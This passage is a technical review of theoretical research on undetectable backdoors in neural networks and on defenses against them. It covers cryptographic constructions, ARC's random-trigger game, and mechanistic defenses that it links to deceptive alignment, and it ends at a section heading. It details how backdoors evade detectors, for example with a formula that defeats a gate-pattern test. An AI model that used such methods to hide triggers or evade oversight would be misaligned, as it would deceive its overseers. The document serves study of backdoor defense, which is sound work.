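Choudhary and colleagues attack ordinary image classifiers after training, but their guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one. They prove only that a detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, without saying how fast. Known algorithms for sparse PCA run in subexponential time, which rules out a negligible bound. In their experiments, the noisy copy that the proof treats as clean agreed with the original model on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images, depending on the model and dataset. A defender who worries about rare inputs might not regard the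 two as equivalent. Eggen and colleagues add that the proof relies on ReLUs, which many modern networks have replaced.

Choudhary and colleagues tried three detectors that attempt to reconstruct the trigger. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. After 20 passes of fine-tuning on 1% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% on one traffic-sign model, but stayed at 99% or higher on two models trained on a standard set of everyday images.

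Any network that tells two classes apart must have internal directions that separate them, and the attack by Eggen and colleagues strengthens one of these directions in the final layer. They conjecture, but do not prove, that detecting the change is intractable for a defender who has no clean copy of the model. None of the five defenses they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. The attack is therefore in much the same position as those from before 2022, which also got past the defenses of their day. It is also unclear how much secrecy helps the attacker, since a defender with sample images could look for separating directions too.

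In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor with two standard Python libraries and found no sign of it in their statistical tests. This shows that the attack is easy to carry out, but adds little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. Undetectability means that no efficient test can find the backdoor, and they ran only a few standard tests. Most of the experiments also used a sampling method that only approximates the distribution in the proof.

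*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses ideas from the 2022 paper for practical attacks and claims that these attacks are impossible to prevent under standard assumptions. The claim is too broad if the backdoor is a signature check that a defender can find in the weights and remove.

### What the attacks require

| Work | What the attacker controls | What the defender sees | Assumption | Cost in model size |
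|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The circuit, just before obfuscation | The whole obfuscated network | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation; for language models, also steganography | Impractically large, for honest models too |
| Draguns and colleagues | The weights | All weights, and possibly the backdoor, but no trigger | A cryptographic function that is hard to reverse | Room for the added cryptographic functions |
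| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers for the first layer | All weights, with unlimited computing power | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's value | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The final layers, after training | All weights | Hardness of sparse PCA | None, but some loss of accuracy |
| Eggen and colleagues | The final layer, after training | All weights, but no clean copy | An unproved conjecture about their own construction | None |

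In all five cases, the attacker either writes some of the weights or controls the randomness that produces them. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues requires the least control: Eve has to sample the first layer herself, but can otherwise use the honest training data and procedure. If the tax office bought only training data from Eve and trained the model on its own machines with its own random numbers, she could not use any of these constructions to plant a backdoor.

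## Catching a randomly chosen trigger at run time

The constructions described so far defeat model-level detection, but input-level detection can still succeed. In work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can reliably recognize triggers if the attacker doesn't choose the trigger and the possible models are not too varied.

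### The rules of the game

Both players know a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, and every model in the game must belong to F. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D and an honest function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads the defender receives f and a fresh random input from D, and on tails it receives f* and x*. It must say which kind of pair it has.

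The backdoored function has to be ε-valid, which means that

f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) and Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

If f* breaks either condition, the defender wins on tails whatever it answers. The defender knows ε, has white-box access to the function it received, and can draw any number of random inputs from D and label them with that function. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

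In the tax office example, Eve starts with an honest model. A randomly chosen taxpayer then asks her for a favor, and she has to produce a model that gets that person's filing wrong. This is closer to the secret whitelist than to the paid alterations, because Eve can't change the filing. If she could choose the trigger herself, she could find two functions that differ on only a few inputs and use either one as the honest model, so the office could only guess.

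Which changes Eve can make depends on the class F. Suppose each model in F flags filings whose income is at least some threshold t. To change the verdict on x*, Eve must move the threshold past it, which also changes the verdict on every income in between. She can do this validly only if x* is among the share ε of filings just above t or the share ε just below it. For most taxpayers she has no valid change to make, so an office that never rejected anything would lose at most a fraction ε of its games.

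Now suppose each model in F flags everyone except up to ten named taxpayers. Eve can add any name to the list, dropping another if the list is full, which changes the verdict on only one or two filings. The class has VC dimension 10, because it can label any ten filings in every possible way but cannot exempt eleven.

### The theorem

Writing d for the VC dimension of F, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence any defender can achieve is

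max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that lies between two fixed multiples of dε when d is large. Their proof supplies the multiples. No strategy can guarantee a win rate above 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, unless that is less than one half, and some strategy always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. The one half is there because the defender can always toss a coin. Defense therefore succeeds when ε is small compared with 1/d and becomes hopeless when ε is about as large as 1/d.

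ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network close to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the proof would guarantee a 99% win rate only if ε were below about 7 in 10 trillion. However, bounds based on VC dimension are known to be weak for neural networks, which often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires. The defender's strategy relies on learning, so it would also need fewer examples than the proof assumes.

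ARC thinks it reasonable to assume that ε is small enough when a model becomes deceptive during ordinary training. If the training set's size is proportional to the parameter count, a much larger ε would make the deceptive model differ from the cooperative one on many training examples, and training would remove the bad behavior. This argument doesn't apply to Eve, who can train on any labels she likes. The office also has no honest model to compare hers with, so it would have to assume a value for ε.

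### Why no defender can do better

The attacker's half of the proof uses a set S of d inputs that F shatters, meaning that F contains a function for every possible labeling of S. The attacker picks one point s in S, gives each of the other d − 1 points probability ε, and puts the remaining probability on s. It labels s with 0, chooses every other label by coin toss, and lets f be a function in F with those labels. When the referee draws x*, the attacker flips the label of that point and switches to a function in F with the new labels, which exists because F shatters S. The attacker gives up only if the referee draws s, whose probability may be too large for a valid change.

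The defender now holds a function with random labels and one point of S. Flipping a random label produces another random label, so even a defender with unlimited computing power can't distinguish f* with x* from f with an ordinary input. The defender can safely accept s, since the attacker never plants a backdoor there, but it has to guess on any other point. It receives one of those points with probability (d − 1)ε, and then loses half the time. If ε is 1/(d − 1) or more, the attacker can spread the probability evenly over the other d − 1 points, so that the defender has to guess every time.

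The rules require the attacker to choose one particular f, but this attacker picks f at random. This makes no difference, because at least one possible f must be at least as bad for the defender as the average.

### Predicting the honest answer

With yes/no labels, a defender who can predict the honest answer can detect triggers. Christiano and colleagues predict it with a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. The method predicts the label of one more random input from m − 1 random labeled examples, and errs with probability at most d/m.

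*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) describes how the predictor works. The predictor first takes all m inputs without their labels and lists every way F can label them. It links two labelings if they differ on exactly one input, and gives each link a direction. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that the directions can always be chosen so that at most d links lead away from any labeling. The predictor then looks at the m − 1 known labels. If these leave only one possible label for the last input, it predicts that label. Otherwise exactly two labelings fit, and it predicts the last input's label in the labeling that the link between them points to.

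*When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) gives a short proof of the error bound. All m inputs come from D, so each is equally likely to be the one without a label. The predictor errs only if the link for that input leads away from the true labeling. At most d of the m inputs have such a link, so the error probability is at most d/m.

For example, the labelings that income thresholds can give to m different incomes form a chain, in which each labeling flags one more income than the one before. If every link points toward the labeling with fewer flags, each labeling has at most one outgoing link, so the error is at most 1/m. This predictor gives the same answers as a learner that sets its threshold at the lowest flagged income in its sample.

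The bound d/m holds on average over samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that for almost any class of practical interest, some versions of the predictor satisfy this bound but do far worse on unlucky samples. An average bound is enough here because only the overall win rate matters in the game. For a more ordinary learner, which picks any function in F that fits the sample, the standard bound on the error is larger by a logarithmic factor.

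### Small samples and many votes

When the model is backdoored, the defender must label its examples with f*. This can spoil the prediction if the sample includes an input on which f and f* differ, which happens with probability at most (m − 1)ε for a sample of m − 1 inputs. If ε is 0.00001, a sample of a million filings could easily include ten such inputs, and a learner that saw enough of them would reproduce f*, including the backdoor. But a sample of 20,000 has at most a 20% chance of including any.

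The sample therefore has to be much smaller than 1/ε. It also has to be much larger than d, or the predictor will be too inaccurate. A sample can meet both conditions only when dε is small, which is what the theorem assumes.

A 20% chance of a spoiled sample is still too high, so the defender repeats the prediction r times with fresh samples and rejects the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the model's answer. The proof counts every spoiled sample as a wrong vote. The samples are independent, and on average at most 20% of them are spoiled. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, the probability that at least 25% are spoiled is at most e^(−r/200).

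Voting doesn't help with inputs that are hard to predict from any sample, because most of the votes on them are wrong. The proof uses Markov's inequality to bound the probability that x* is such an input, by which a non-negative quantity with an average of d/m exceeds a quarter with probability at most 4d/m. This step requires the attacker to fix f before the referee draws x*, so that predicting f at x* is no harder on average than predicting it at any other random input.

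For the majority to be wrong about a backdoored model, at least a quarter of the votes must be wrong for one of these two reasons. The defender therefore fails with probability at most 4d/m + e^(−r/200). When the model is honest no samples are spoiled, and a wrong verdict requires more than half of the votes to fail, which has probability at most 2d/m. Averaging over the coin toss gives a failure probability of at most

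3d/m + ½e^(−r/200).

The proof sets m just above 1/(5ε), which makes 3d/m less than 15dε, and takes enough votes to make the other term negligible.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, had used the same voting method against a different attacker. This attacker knows which randomly drawn test input it wants the learner to get wrong, and can replace up to a share η of the n training examples. The learner splits the training set into about 7ηn blocks, trains on each block, and takes a vote. The attacker's ηn changes can spoil only about one block in seven. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the error is at most 42dη and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

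In their setting, larger blocks mean fewer votes, because the training set has a fixed size. A defender who holds the suspect model can keep using it to label new examples, and can therefore choose the sample size and the number of votes separately.

### A worked example

For a class of VC dimension 10 and ε = 0.00001, the proof uses samples of about 20,000 examples, so 3d/m is about 0.15%. With 2,000 votes, the other term adds only 0.002%, and the defender labels 40 million examples in all. With a single vote, the best compromise would be a sample of about 1,400, and the same reasoning would give a failure probability of up to 1.4%, about nine times the bound with 2,000 votes.

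The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as ε grows, with d = 10 and 2,000 votes throughout. The last column gives the failure rate the attacker can force on every defender.

| ε | Examples per sample | This defender fails at most | Every defender fails at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 20,000 | 0.15% | 0.0045% |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 1.5% | 0.045% |
| 0.001 | 200 | 15% | 0.45% |
| 0.01 | 20 | no useful bound | 4.5% |

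In the bottom row, the predictor learns a class of VC dimension 10 from 20 examples, and its error bound is 48%. The formula then bounds the failure probability by a number above 1, so it gives no guarantee. The defender might still do well in practice, because the proof's bound is very loose.

In the whitelist class, suppose the pile holds a million filings, the honest model exempts fewer than ten taxpayers, and Eve has added one more. A sample of 20,000 filings includes the new name about 2% of the time. The other samples contain no evidence that this person is exempt, so a predictor whose links point toward fewer exemptions predicts that the honest model flags the filing. About 98% of the votes contradict Eve's model, and the office rejects its answer.

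But the office would also reject the honest model's own exemptions, because they are just as rare. The method cannot distinguish planted exceptions from legitimate ones, and it works in the game only because a random filing is very unlikely to be a legitimate exception. In this example, there would be fewer than ten false alarms in a million filings, while the general bound of 2d/m would allow about a thousand.

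### Averaging over nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues also give a strategy that involves no relearning. The defender doesn't trust the suspect function on the input at hand, but knows that it is close to f overall, so it consults other functions in the neighborhood. Let f′ be the function it received and |h − f′| the share of inputs from D on which h and f′ differ. The defender starts with a prior P, a set of probabilities for the functions in F that doesn't depend on f′. It then draws a function h with probability proportional to

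P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|),

and accepts the input if h and f′ give the same answer on it. Physicists call this kind of weighting a Boltzmann distribution, and the resulting probabilities are the Boltzmann posterior. The number m plays the part of the sample size in the voting strategy, since a function at distance |h − f′| would agree with f′ on m random examples with probability of about exp(−m|h − f′|).

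If m is too large, the defender draws only functions that are nearly identical to f′ and may share its backdoor. If m is too small, the functions are too far from f to predict its answers. The proof balances these risks by setting m = 1/ε. Replacing f with f* changes every distance by at most ε, which changes the probability of drawing any given function by a factor of at most e^(2mε) = e², or about 7.4. So if functions drawn around f would get x* wrong with probability q, those drawn around f* get it wrong with probability at most 7.4q, however carefully the attacker fitted f* to x*.

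With a suitable prior, the strategy fails with probability at most on the order of dε · log(1/(dε)). This is worse than the voting bound by a logarithmic factor, which is about 9 when d = 10 and ε = 0.00001. The extra factor appears because the weighting never rules out any function completely. For some classes no prior removes this factor, so a proof of this kind cannot give a better general bound.

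Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think this approach is more promising for real backdoors. It needs a single draw instead of many rounds of relearning. A defender might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the suspect model's weights, although the theorem covers only the exact distribution. The defender can also measure how far the drawn functions typically are from f′ on ordinary inputs. If they are close and mε is not too large, the guarantee holds for that model, even if the VC dimension of its class is too large for the general theorem to be useful.

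### The cost of the exact strategy

The voting strategy takes exponential time, as Christiano and colleagues point out, because the predictor has to search for suitable directions for the links between labelings. With the whitelist class and 20,001 filings, there are about 3 × 10³⁶ labelings, and the number can grow exponentially with d. For the whitelist class, the office can get the same predictions more quickly by assuming that everyone is flagged unless the sample shows otherwise, but other classes may have no such shortcut. The exact Boltzmann strategy also takes a lot of computation in general, because it assigns a weight to every function in F, and a class whose functions take k bits to describe can have 2ᵏ members.

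ARC argues that defenses requiring this much computation are worth studying because approximations that require less may work well, just as gradient descent works well in place of an ideal learner. If F has an efficient learner, the defender can use it instead of the predictor and take the vote as before.

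## When defense is easier than learning and when it is infeasible

When the defender's computing time is limited, the VC dimension no longer determines who wins the game. If each member of a class can be described in k bits, the class has at most 2ᵏ members, and its VC dimension is at most k. A defender with unlimited time therefore wins almost every game on any class with reasonably short descriptions, as long as ε is well below 1/k. An efficient defender also wins on some of these classes, but on others it can do no better than guess at random.

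### Efficient defendability

Let n be the number of bits in an input. Christiano and colleagues call a class F efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), a strategy that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins the random-trigger game with probability at least 1 − δ. Almost no class would qualify without the condition on ε, because even an unlimited defender can only guess once ε is slightly above 1/d.

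Every class with an efficient PAC learner is efficiently defendable, because the learner can take the slow predictor's place in the vote. In each round, the defender learns a rule that has error at most δ/12, except with probability δ/12, and applies it to the input at hand. The prediction is then wrong with probability at most δ/6. The learner needs some polynomial number m of examples, and the defender can choose p so that ε is below 1/(5m), which keeps the chance of a spoiled sample under 20%. With slightly more than 200 · ln(1/δ) votes, the bound on the failure probability is

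3 · δ/6 + ½e^(−r/200) < δ/2 + δ/2 = δ,

where r is the number of votes.

For the income thresholds and δ = 1%, the office would take 922 votes. Each vote needs about 8,500 examples to reach the required accuracy, so the office would label roughly 8 million filings with Eve's model. The guarantee holds if Eve's model differs from the honest one on fewer than about one filing in 42,500.

### Defense without learning

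The converse fails, because some classes are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove this first in the random oracle model, an idealization in which all programs can consult the same enormous table of coin tosses. Their class has 2ⁿ functions, one for each n-bit key K. The function f_K maps an input x to the coin toss stored under the pair (K, x).

Labeled examples reveal some of the coin tosses in a function's table but give no evidence about the rest. A learner could search for the key by comparing the examples with the oracle's entries under each key, but there are 2ⁿ keys. It can't succeed without the key either. In 1.5ⁿ steps, a learner can write down fewer than 2^(1.5ⁿ) different rules, and any rule that doesn't consult the oracle agrees with a given f_K on three quarters of all inputs with probability at most e^(−2ⁿ⁻³). For n = 40, there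 are about 2^(11 million) possible rules, each with a probability of at most e^(−137 billion) of agreeing that often.

The defender can win on the class by accepting every input. Two random functions differ on about half of all inputs, so when Eve sees the trigger, the class almost certainly contains no second function close enough to the first. She could choose a distribution D concentrated on a few inputs, but each would then have probability above ε, so changing the answer on any of them would break the rules.

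Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example is unsatisfying, since there is never a valid backdoor to detect. They fix this by enlarging the class so that each function consists of a random function, one special input, and the answer to give on that input. Under the uniform distribution, Eve can now always insert a valid backdoor by making x* the special input. This changes the answer only on x* and possibly on the previous special input, so ε can be as small as 2/2ⁿ.

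The special input is written in the function's description, so the defender only has to check whether the given input matches it. When inputs are drawn uniformly, this check raises a false alarm with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Learning the class is still infeasible. In the tax office analogy, Eve's format has a field for the name of one exempt taxpayer, and the office reads that field. This construction proves that a real detection strategy can be faster than any learner, but the defense works only because Eve has to write down the trigger in this format.

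The oracle is another weakness. Christiano and colleagues can remove it by choosing one random table in advance and building the class from that. But the table needs 2²ⁿ entries, so for n = 100 it would be too large to store, and the functions could not be run. They conjecture that if one-way functions exist, some class of functions that are all efficient to evaluate is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The natural candidate replaces the table with a pseudorandom function.

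The obstacle is that two keys of a pseudorandom function may produce almost the same function. We can add a second part a to the key of any pseudorandom function and reverse the function's answer on input a. An efficient observer who doesn't know a will almost never try it, so the result is still pseudorandom. Yet two keys that differ only in a give functions that disagree on just two inputs. The definition of pseudorandomness therefore doesn't guarantee the large distances that made the random class safe. Christiano and colleagues thought that overcoming this obstacle "might not be too challenging", but the version they published in 2025 still presents the statement as a conjecture.

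### Triggers that no efficient defender can recognize

Efficient defense is impossible for sufficiently rich classes under standard cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. ARC notes that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function F_K, where K is the key. Anyone with K can choose an input x* and make a punctured key that computes F_K correctly everywhere except at x*. The missing value F_K(x*) looks like a fair coin toss to an efficient observer who has only the punctured key.

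The pseudorandom function of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali can be adapted in this way. It uses a binary tree with K at the root. A pseudorandom generator stretches the string at each node into two strings, one for each child. The bits of the input give a path down the tree, and the function's value is a bit of the string at the end. To puncture the key at the input 011, one releases the strings at nodes 1, 00 and 010, which lie just off its path. These are enough to compute the values on the other seven inputs but reveal nothing useful about the value on 011. For n-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of n strings.

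The attacker makes D uniform, picks K at random and lets the honest model f be an obfuscated circuit for F_K. After the referee draws x*, the attacker obfuscates the following program to obtain the backdoored model:

f*(x) = F_K(x), computed with the punctured key, if x ≠ x*, and 1 − F_K(x*) if x = x*.

The program contains the reversed answer as a fixed bit. The two models differ on a single input, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ, the smallest value possible for a valid backdoor under this distribution.

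To show that no efficient defender can tell f with a random input x from f* with x*, the proof introduces a third model f̃, which is built like f* but contains the correct answer F_K(x*) instead of the reversed one. It then moves from the first pair to the second in three steps:

(f, x) → (f, x*) → (f̃, x*) → (f*, x*).

The first step changes nothing that a defender could observe, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker chose f without knowing x*, so x* is just another random input.

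In the second step, f and f̃ give the same answer on every input, but one uses the full key and the other uses a punctured key and one stored answer. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides this difference if the attacker pads the two programs to the same size.

The third step reverses the stored answer. If a defender could notice this, someone with only the punctured key, x* and a bit could use the defender to help tell whether the bit was F_K(x*) or a coin toss, which puncturing is supposed to prevent. They would store the bit in the program, obfuscate the program, and give the result to the defender. The result would be f̃ if the bit were F_K(x*), and f̃ or f* with equal probability if it were a coin toss.

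An efficient defender gains at most a negligible advantage from each of the three steps, and from all three together. A defender with unlimited time could still win by finding a key whose function matches the model almost everywhere and using it to compute the honest answer. If the attacker revealed the original key, the same check would be easy.

This concealment is stronger than in the constructions that defeat model-level detection, because the defender has the trigger and still can't recognize it. The defender also can't destroy the trigger by rounding or rewording the input, because x* is an ordinary random input with no hidden password.

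*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which compares several kinds of attack and defense, points out that the attacker in this game can also choose the distribution. The circuit proof uses this ability only to pick the uniform distribution. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* keeps the distribution fixed and reaches a related impossibility result with different cryptographic tools.

A more serious limitation is that the honest model's answers look like coin tosses, so it would be useless for detecting fraud. The attack needs some unpredictability, because a defender who could efficiently predict the honest answers would catch the trigger. But a useful model could be unpredictable in part. For example, Eve's model could use a keyed function to pick half of all borderline filings for a random audit, so that taxpayers couldn't anticipate the choice. Eve could then move one borderline taxpayer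 from one half to the other, and by the same argument, an efficient defender wouldn't catch the change.

The proof also relies on a deliberately obfuscated circuit, and it doesn't show whether ordinary training could install anything similar. Kaneko's theorem about reconstructing trigger rules doesn't apply to these functions, because it covers only efficiently learnable classes. ARC suggests that a "private" puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured keys hide which input is missing, might make the obfuscator unnecessary.

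### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a form by checking one yes/no box at a time. Each answer determines which box to check next, until the tree reaches a leaf, which gives the verdict. Christiano and colleagues study trees with at most s leaves under the uniform distribution, in which each box is independently ticked with probability 1/2.

The defender runs the suspect decision tree once on the given input and counts the distinct input bits the tree reads. This count is the depth of the leaf the input reaches, and the defender rejects the input if the depth is too large. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so only a small fraction of inputs reach any given deep leaf.

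The defense works because a rare exception requires many checks. Let the honest tree check a boxes on x* and the backdoored tree check b. Any form that matches x* on all of these boxes reaches the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on it just as they do on x*. At least a share 2^(−a−b) of all forms match in this way. This share can't exceed ε, so

a + b ≥ log₂(1/ε).

Suppose the trees have up to 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The two depths must then add up to at least 40, so in at least one tree the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. A random form reaches any given leaf that deep with probability at most 2⁻²⁰. Each tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so the probability that a random form reaches one of them is below 0.1%.

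The referee draws x* after the attacker has fixed the honest tree, so the honest tree is almost certainly shallow at x*, and the backdoored tree has to be deep there. A defender that rejects every input at depth 20 or more therefore wins more than 99.9% of games, whichever tree it receives.

For example, suppose Eve wants to reverse the verdict on one filing that ends at depth 10. She can replace that filing's leaf with a chain of 30 more checks in which every exit except the last gives the old verdict. This adds only 30 leaves to the tree and changes the verdict on one form in a trillion. But the favored filing now passes through 40 checks, which the office can see as soon as it runs the tree.

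This defense is much faster than learning because the depth check evaluates the tree only once and uses no other examples. Nobody seems to know an efficient algorithm that learns polynomial-size trees from random examples under the uniform distribution. Efficient algorithms exist for learners that can choose their own inputs, but they generally have to query the tree at least about n times. A defender who holds the model can choose inputs, so learning already gives an efficient, though slower, defense. Decision trees are therefore not an example of a class that can be defended but not learned.

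The depth check is fast, but it tolerates only very small backdoors. In general it needs ε < δ²/s², which is one in a trillion for a tree with s = 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.1%. Such a tree over 100 boxes takes fewer than 10,000 bits to describe, so its class has a VC dimension below 10,000. The slow voting strategy would therefore guarantee the same win rate for any ε up to about 7 in a billion, thousands of times larger than the depth check allows.

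The proof also relies on the boxes being independent. On real tax forms many boxes are correlated, so a filing can pass through 20 checks and still be typical. And if two boxes nearly always agree, two common paths may share almost no filings, which breaks the bound on a + b. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar approach works for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even without uniform inputs, but they haven't proved it.

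### Mechanistic defenses

The depth check uses how the suspect tree reaches its answer on the given input, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call defenses that exploit a model's structure in this way mechanistic, and they are especially interested in using them against deceptive alignment. Relearning a model may not help there, since they suppose that a similar learning process made it deceptive. A mechanistic defense might instead find the part of the model that infers it is no longer in training, which would be active on triggers and inactive on most ordinary inputs.

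A Boolean formula combines its inputs with AND, OR and NOT gates, and each gate with two inputs can receive four patterns of true and false. A simple way to extend the idea to formulas is for the defender to reject an input if any gate receives a pattern that is very unlikely on random inputs.

This would catch a backdoor written in the obvious way. Let the honest formula be f = xₙ AND xₙ₋₁, and let the backdoored formula be

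f* = (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁).

The two formulas differ only on the input where every bit is 1 except the last. On that input the first bracket is true, which happens with probability only 2^(−(n−1)) on random inputs, so the OR gate receives a very rare pattern.

Thomas Read found an equivalent formula that defeats this test. It starts with v₁ = x₁ and then computes

vₖ = (vₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ

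for k = 2, 3 and so on up to n − 1. The last value is the output. If xₙ is 1, each vₖ is simply equal to xₖ, so the output is xₙ₋₁, exactly as in the honest formula. If xₙ is 0, vₖ is true only when x₁ to xₖ are all true, so the formula quietly computes the long AND of the backdoor.

The same gates do both jobs. When xₙ is 1, which happens on half of all inputs, the values passing through the gates are ordinary random bits, so every gate receives each of its four input patterns with probability at least 1/8. On the trigger, each OR gate receives one true and one false input, and each final AND gate receives two true inputs. None of these patterns is unusual for a single gate.

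A defender who looked at pairs of distant wires would do better, because the combination of a true vₖ and xₙ = 0 has probability 2^(−k−1) and becomes extremely rare as k grows. This test catches Read's formula, though an attacker who knew about it could look for a formula that passes. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting a formula before inspecting it, since the obvious version of the same function reveals the backdoor. If their cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient rewriting can always expose the trigger in general circuits, because it would provide the defense they proved impossible.

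ARC has continued to look for mechanistic methods. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on its later work, describes the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the underlying structure can estimate it at least as well. The depth check is a small example. The office would have to sample about a million forms to expect one to reach a particular leaf at depth 20, but it can calculate the probability directly from the depth. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announces that he is back as executive director to develop mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect misalignment.

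Experimental work on mechanistic anomaly detection has the related goal of flagging outputs that a model produced by abnormal internal processes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) approaches this by attributing the model's outputs to trusted data. Its main test is backdoor detection, and it also reports competitive results on adversarial examples and inputs unlike the training data.

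### The open question about shallow circuits

Nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists finding one as a central theoretical challenge. Christiano and colleagues propose a candidate, the class of polynomial-size circuits with logarithmic depth. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, and in this class it grows at most in proportion to log n. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, so Read's example is directly relevant to this candidate.

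Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can learn this class of shallow circuits if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Computing one means recovering a number from the remainder left when its cube is divided by a product of two large unknown primes. If the class is efficiently defendable, it would be the natural example Christiano and colleagues want of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. If not, an attacker could hide triggers even in shallow circuits from a defender who reads every gate. The obfuscation proof doesn't settle whether the class is defendable, because an obfuscated circuit has polynomial size but may be deep.

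Shallow circuits can contain backdoors. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows that forcing a circuit to give a chosen answer on every input that matches a pattern of t bits takes at most 2t + 2 extra gates. Targeting a single 100-bit input takes at most 202 extra gates and adds only one level to a circuit that is already nine levels deep.

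The hardness result built on this calculation concerns a defender who tries to certify a circuit from labeled examples. A defender who can read the circuit might find the added gates and compare each input with their pattern, unless the attacker disguised them. As of October 2026, two questions apparently remained open: whether an efficient defender can always see through such disguises in a shallow circuit, and whether the conjecture about one-way functions is true.

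## Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Cryptographic backdoors defeat defenders who try to find them. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the search in their 2024 paper, published at the theory conference STOC in 2025. They treat the suspect model as a source of mostly correct answers and use those answers to build a clean model, following the same steps whether or not Eve planted a backdoor. The method needs only black-box access, so it doesn't matter whether Eve trained, crafted or obfuscated her model. But it works only if the true labels follow a suitable pattern.

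### Programs that correct themselves

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on getting correct answers out of faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u and rely on the identity

x + y = (x + u) + (y − u).

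The user asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and then for the sum of the two results. Each of these calls fails about 15% of the time, so all three succeed at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes the chance of an error shrink exponentially with the number of repetitions. There is still a tiny chance that the program's random errors cluster around the questions that x and y lead to. The user never finds out whether the program was wrong about x + y.

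This repair would not stop an attacker who could choose where the errors go. Eve could make the program wrong on every sum that begins with x, which is a tiny share of all sums when n is large, and the user's first call would then always fail. The user needs questions that look random whatever x and y are. Multiplication allows this, provided the user can add reliably. The user picks random numbers u and v and computes

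xy = uv + u(y − v) + (x − u)v + (x − u)(y − v).

In each of the four products, the two factors form a uniformly random pair. If a multiplication program is wrong on 5% of all pairs, each round fails with probability at most 20%, no matter which pairs Eve chose. After 101 rounds, the majority answer is wrong with probability below one in 50 million. This works because multiplication is random self-reducible, meaning that one can compute the answer on any input from answers on random inputs.

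The mitigation proposed in 2022, which averages a model's answers over small random variations of an input, lacks this protection. Vafa explains that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the entire neighborhood of a chosen input. This neighborhood is usually such a small part of the whole distribution that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

### What a secure mitigator must achieve

Goldwasser and colleagues define success by comparison with a canonical model, drawn from a clean distribution that the defender chose. This could be the distribution of models that an honest training run on the office's own data would produce. The mitigator can query Eve's model f* and draw clean samples, which are random filings with their true labels. It is secure if, for every f* with an error rate of at most ε₀, its output g meets two conditions:

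- g has an error rate of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.
- g has almost the same distribution as a canonical model.

Here the error rate is the share of filings on which a model's answer differs from the true label.

The canonical distribution may depend on the true data but not on f*, so a single distribution must fit every accurate model Eve could send. Vafa expresses the same requirement with a simulator, an imaginary program that has clean data but no access to Eve's model. If the simulator can produce nearly the same distribution of answers as the mitigator on every input, then Eve's choices have almost no effect on the mitigator's answers.

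The strictest way to measure "almost the same" is the total variation distance, which is the largest value of

|Pr[g ∈ A] − Pr[g′ ∈ A]|

over all sets A of models, where g is the mitigator's output and g′ is a canonical model. A mitigator is total-variation secure if this distance is negligible in a security parameter s, which the defender can raise by doing more work. For example, let A be the set of models that approve one particular taxpayer's filing. If a canonical model approves it with probability 3% and the distance is one in a billion, the cleaned model also approves it with probability 3%, give or take one in a billion, whatever Eve did.

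### Why this counts as security

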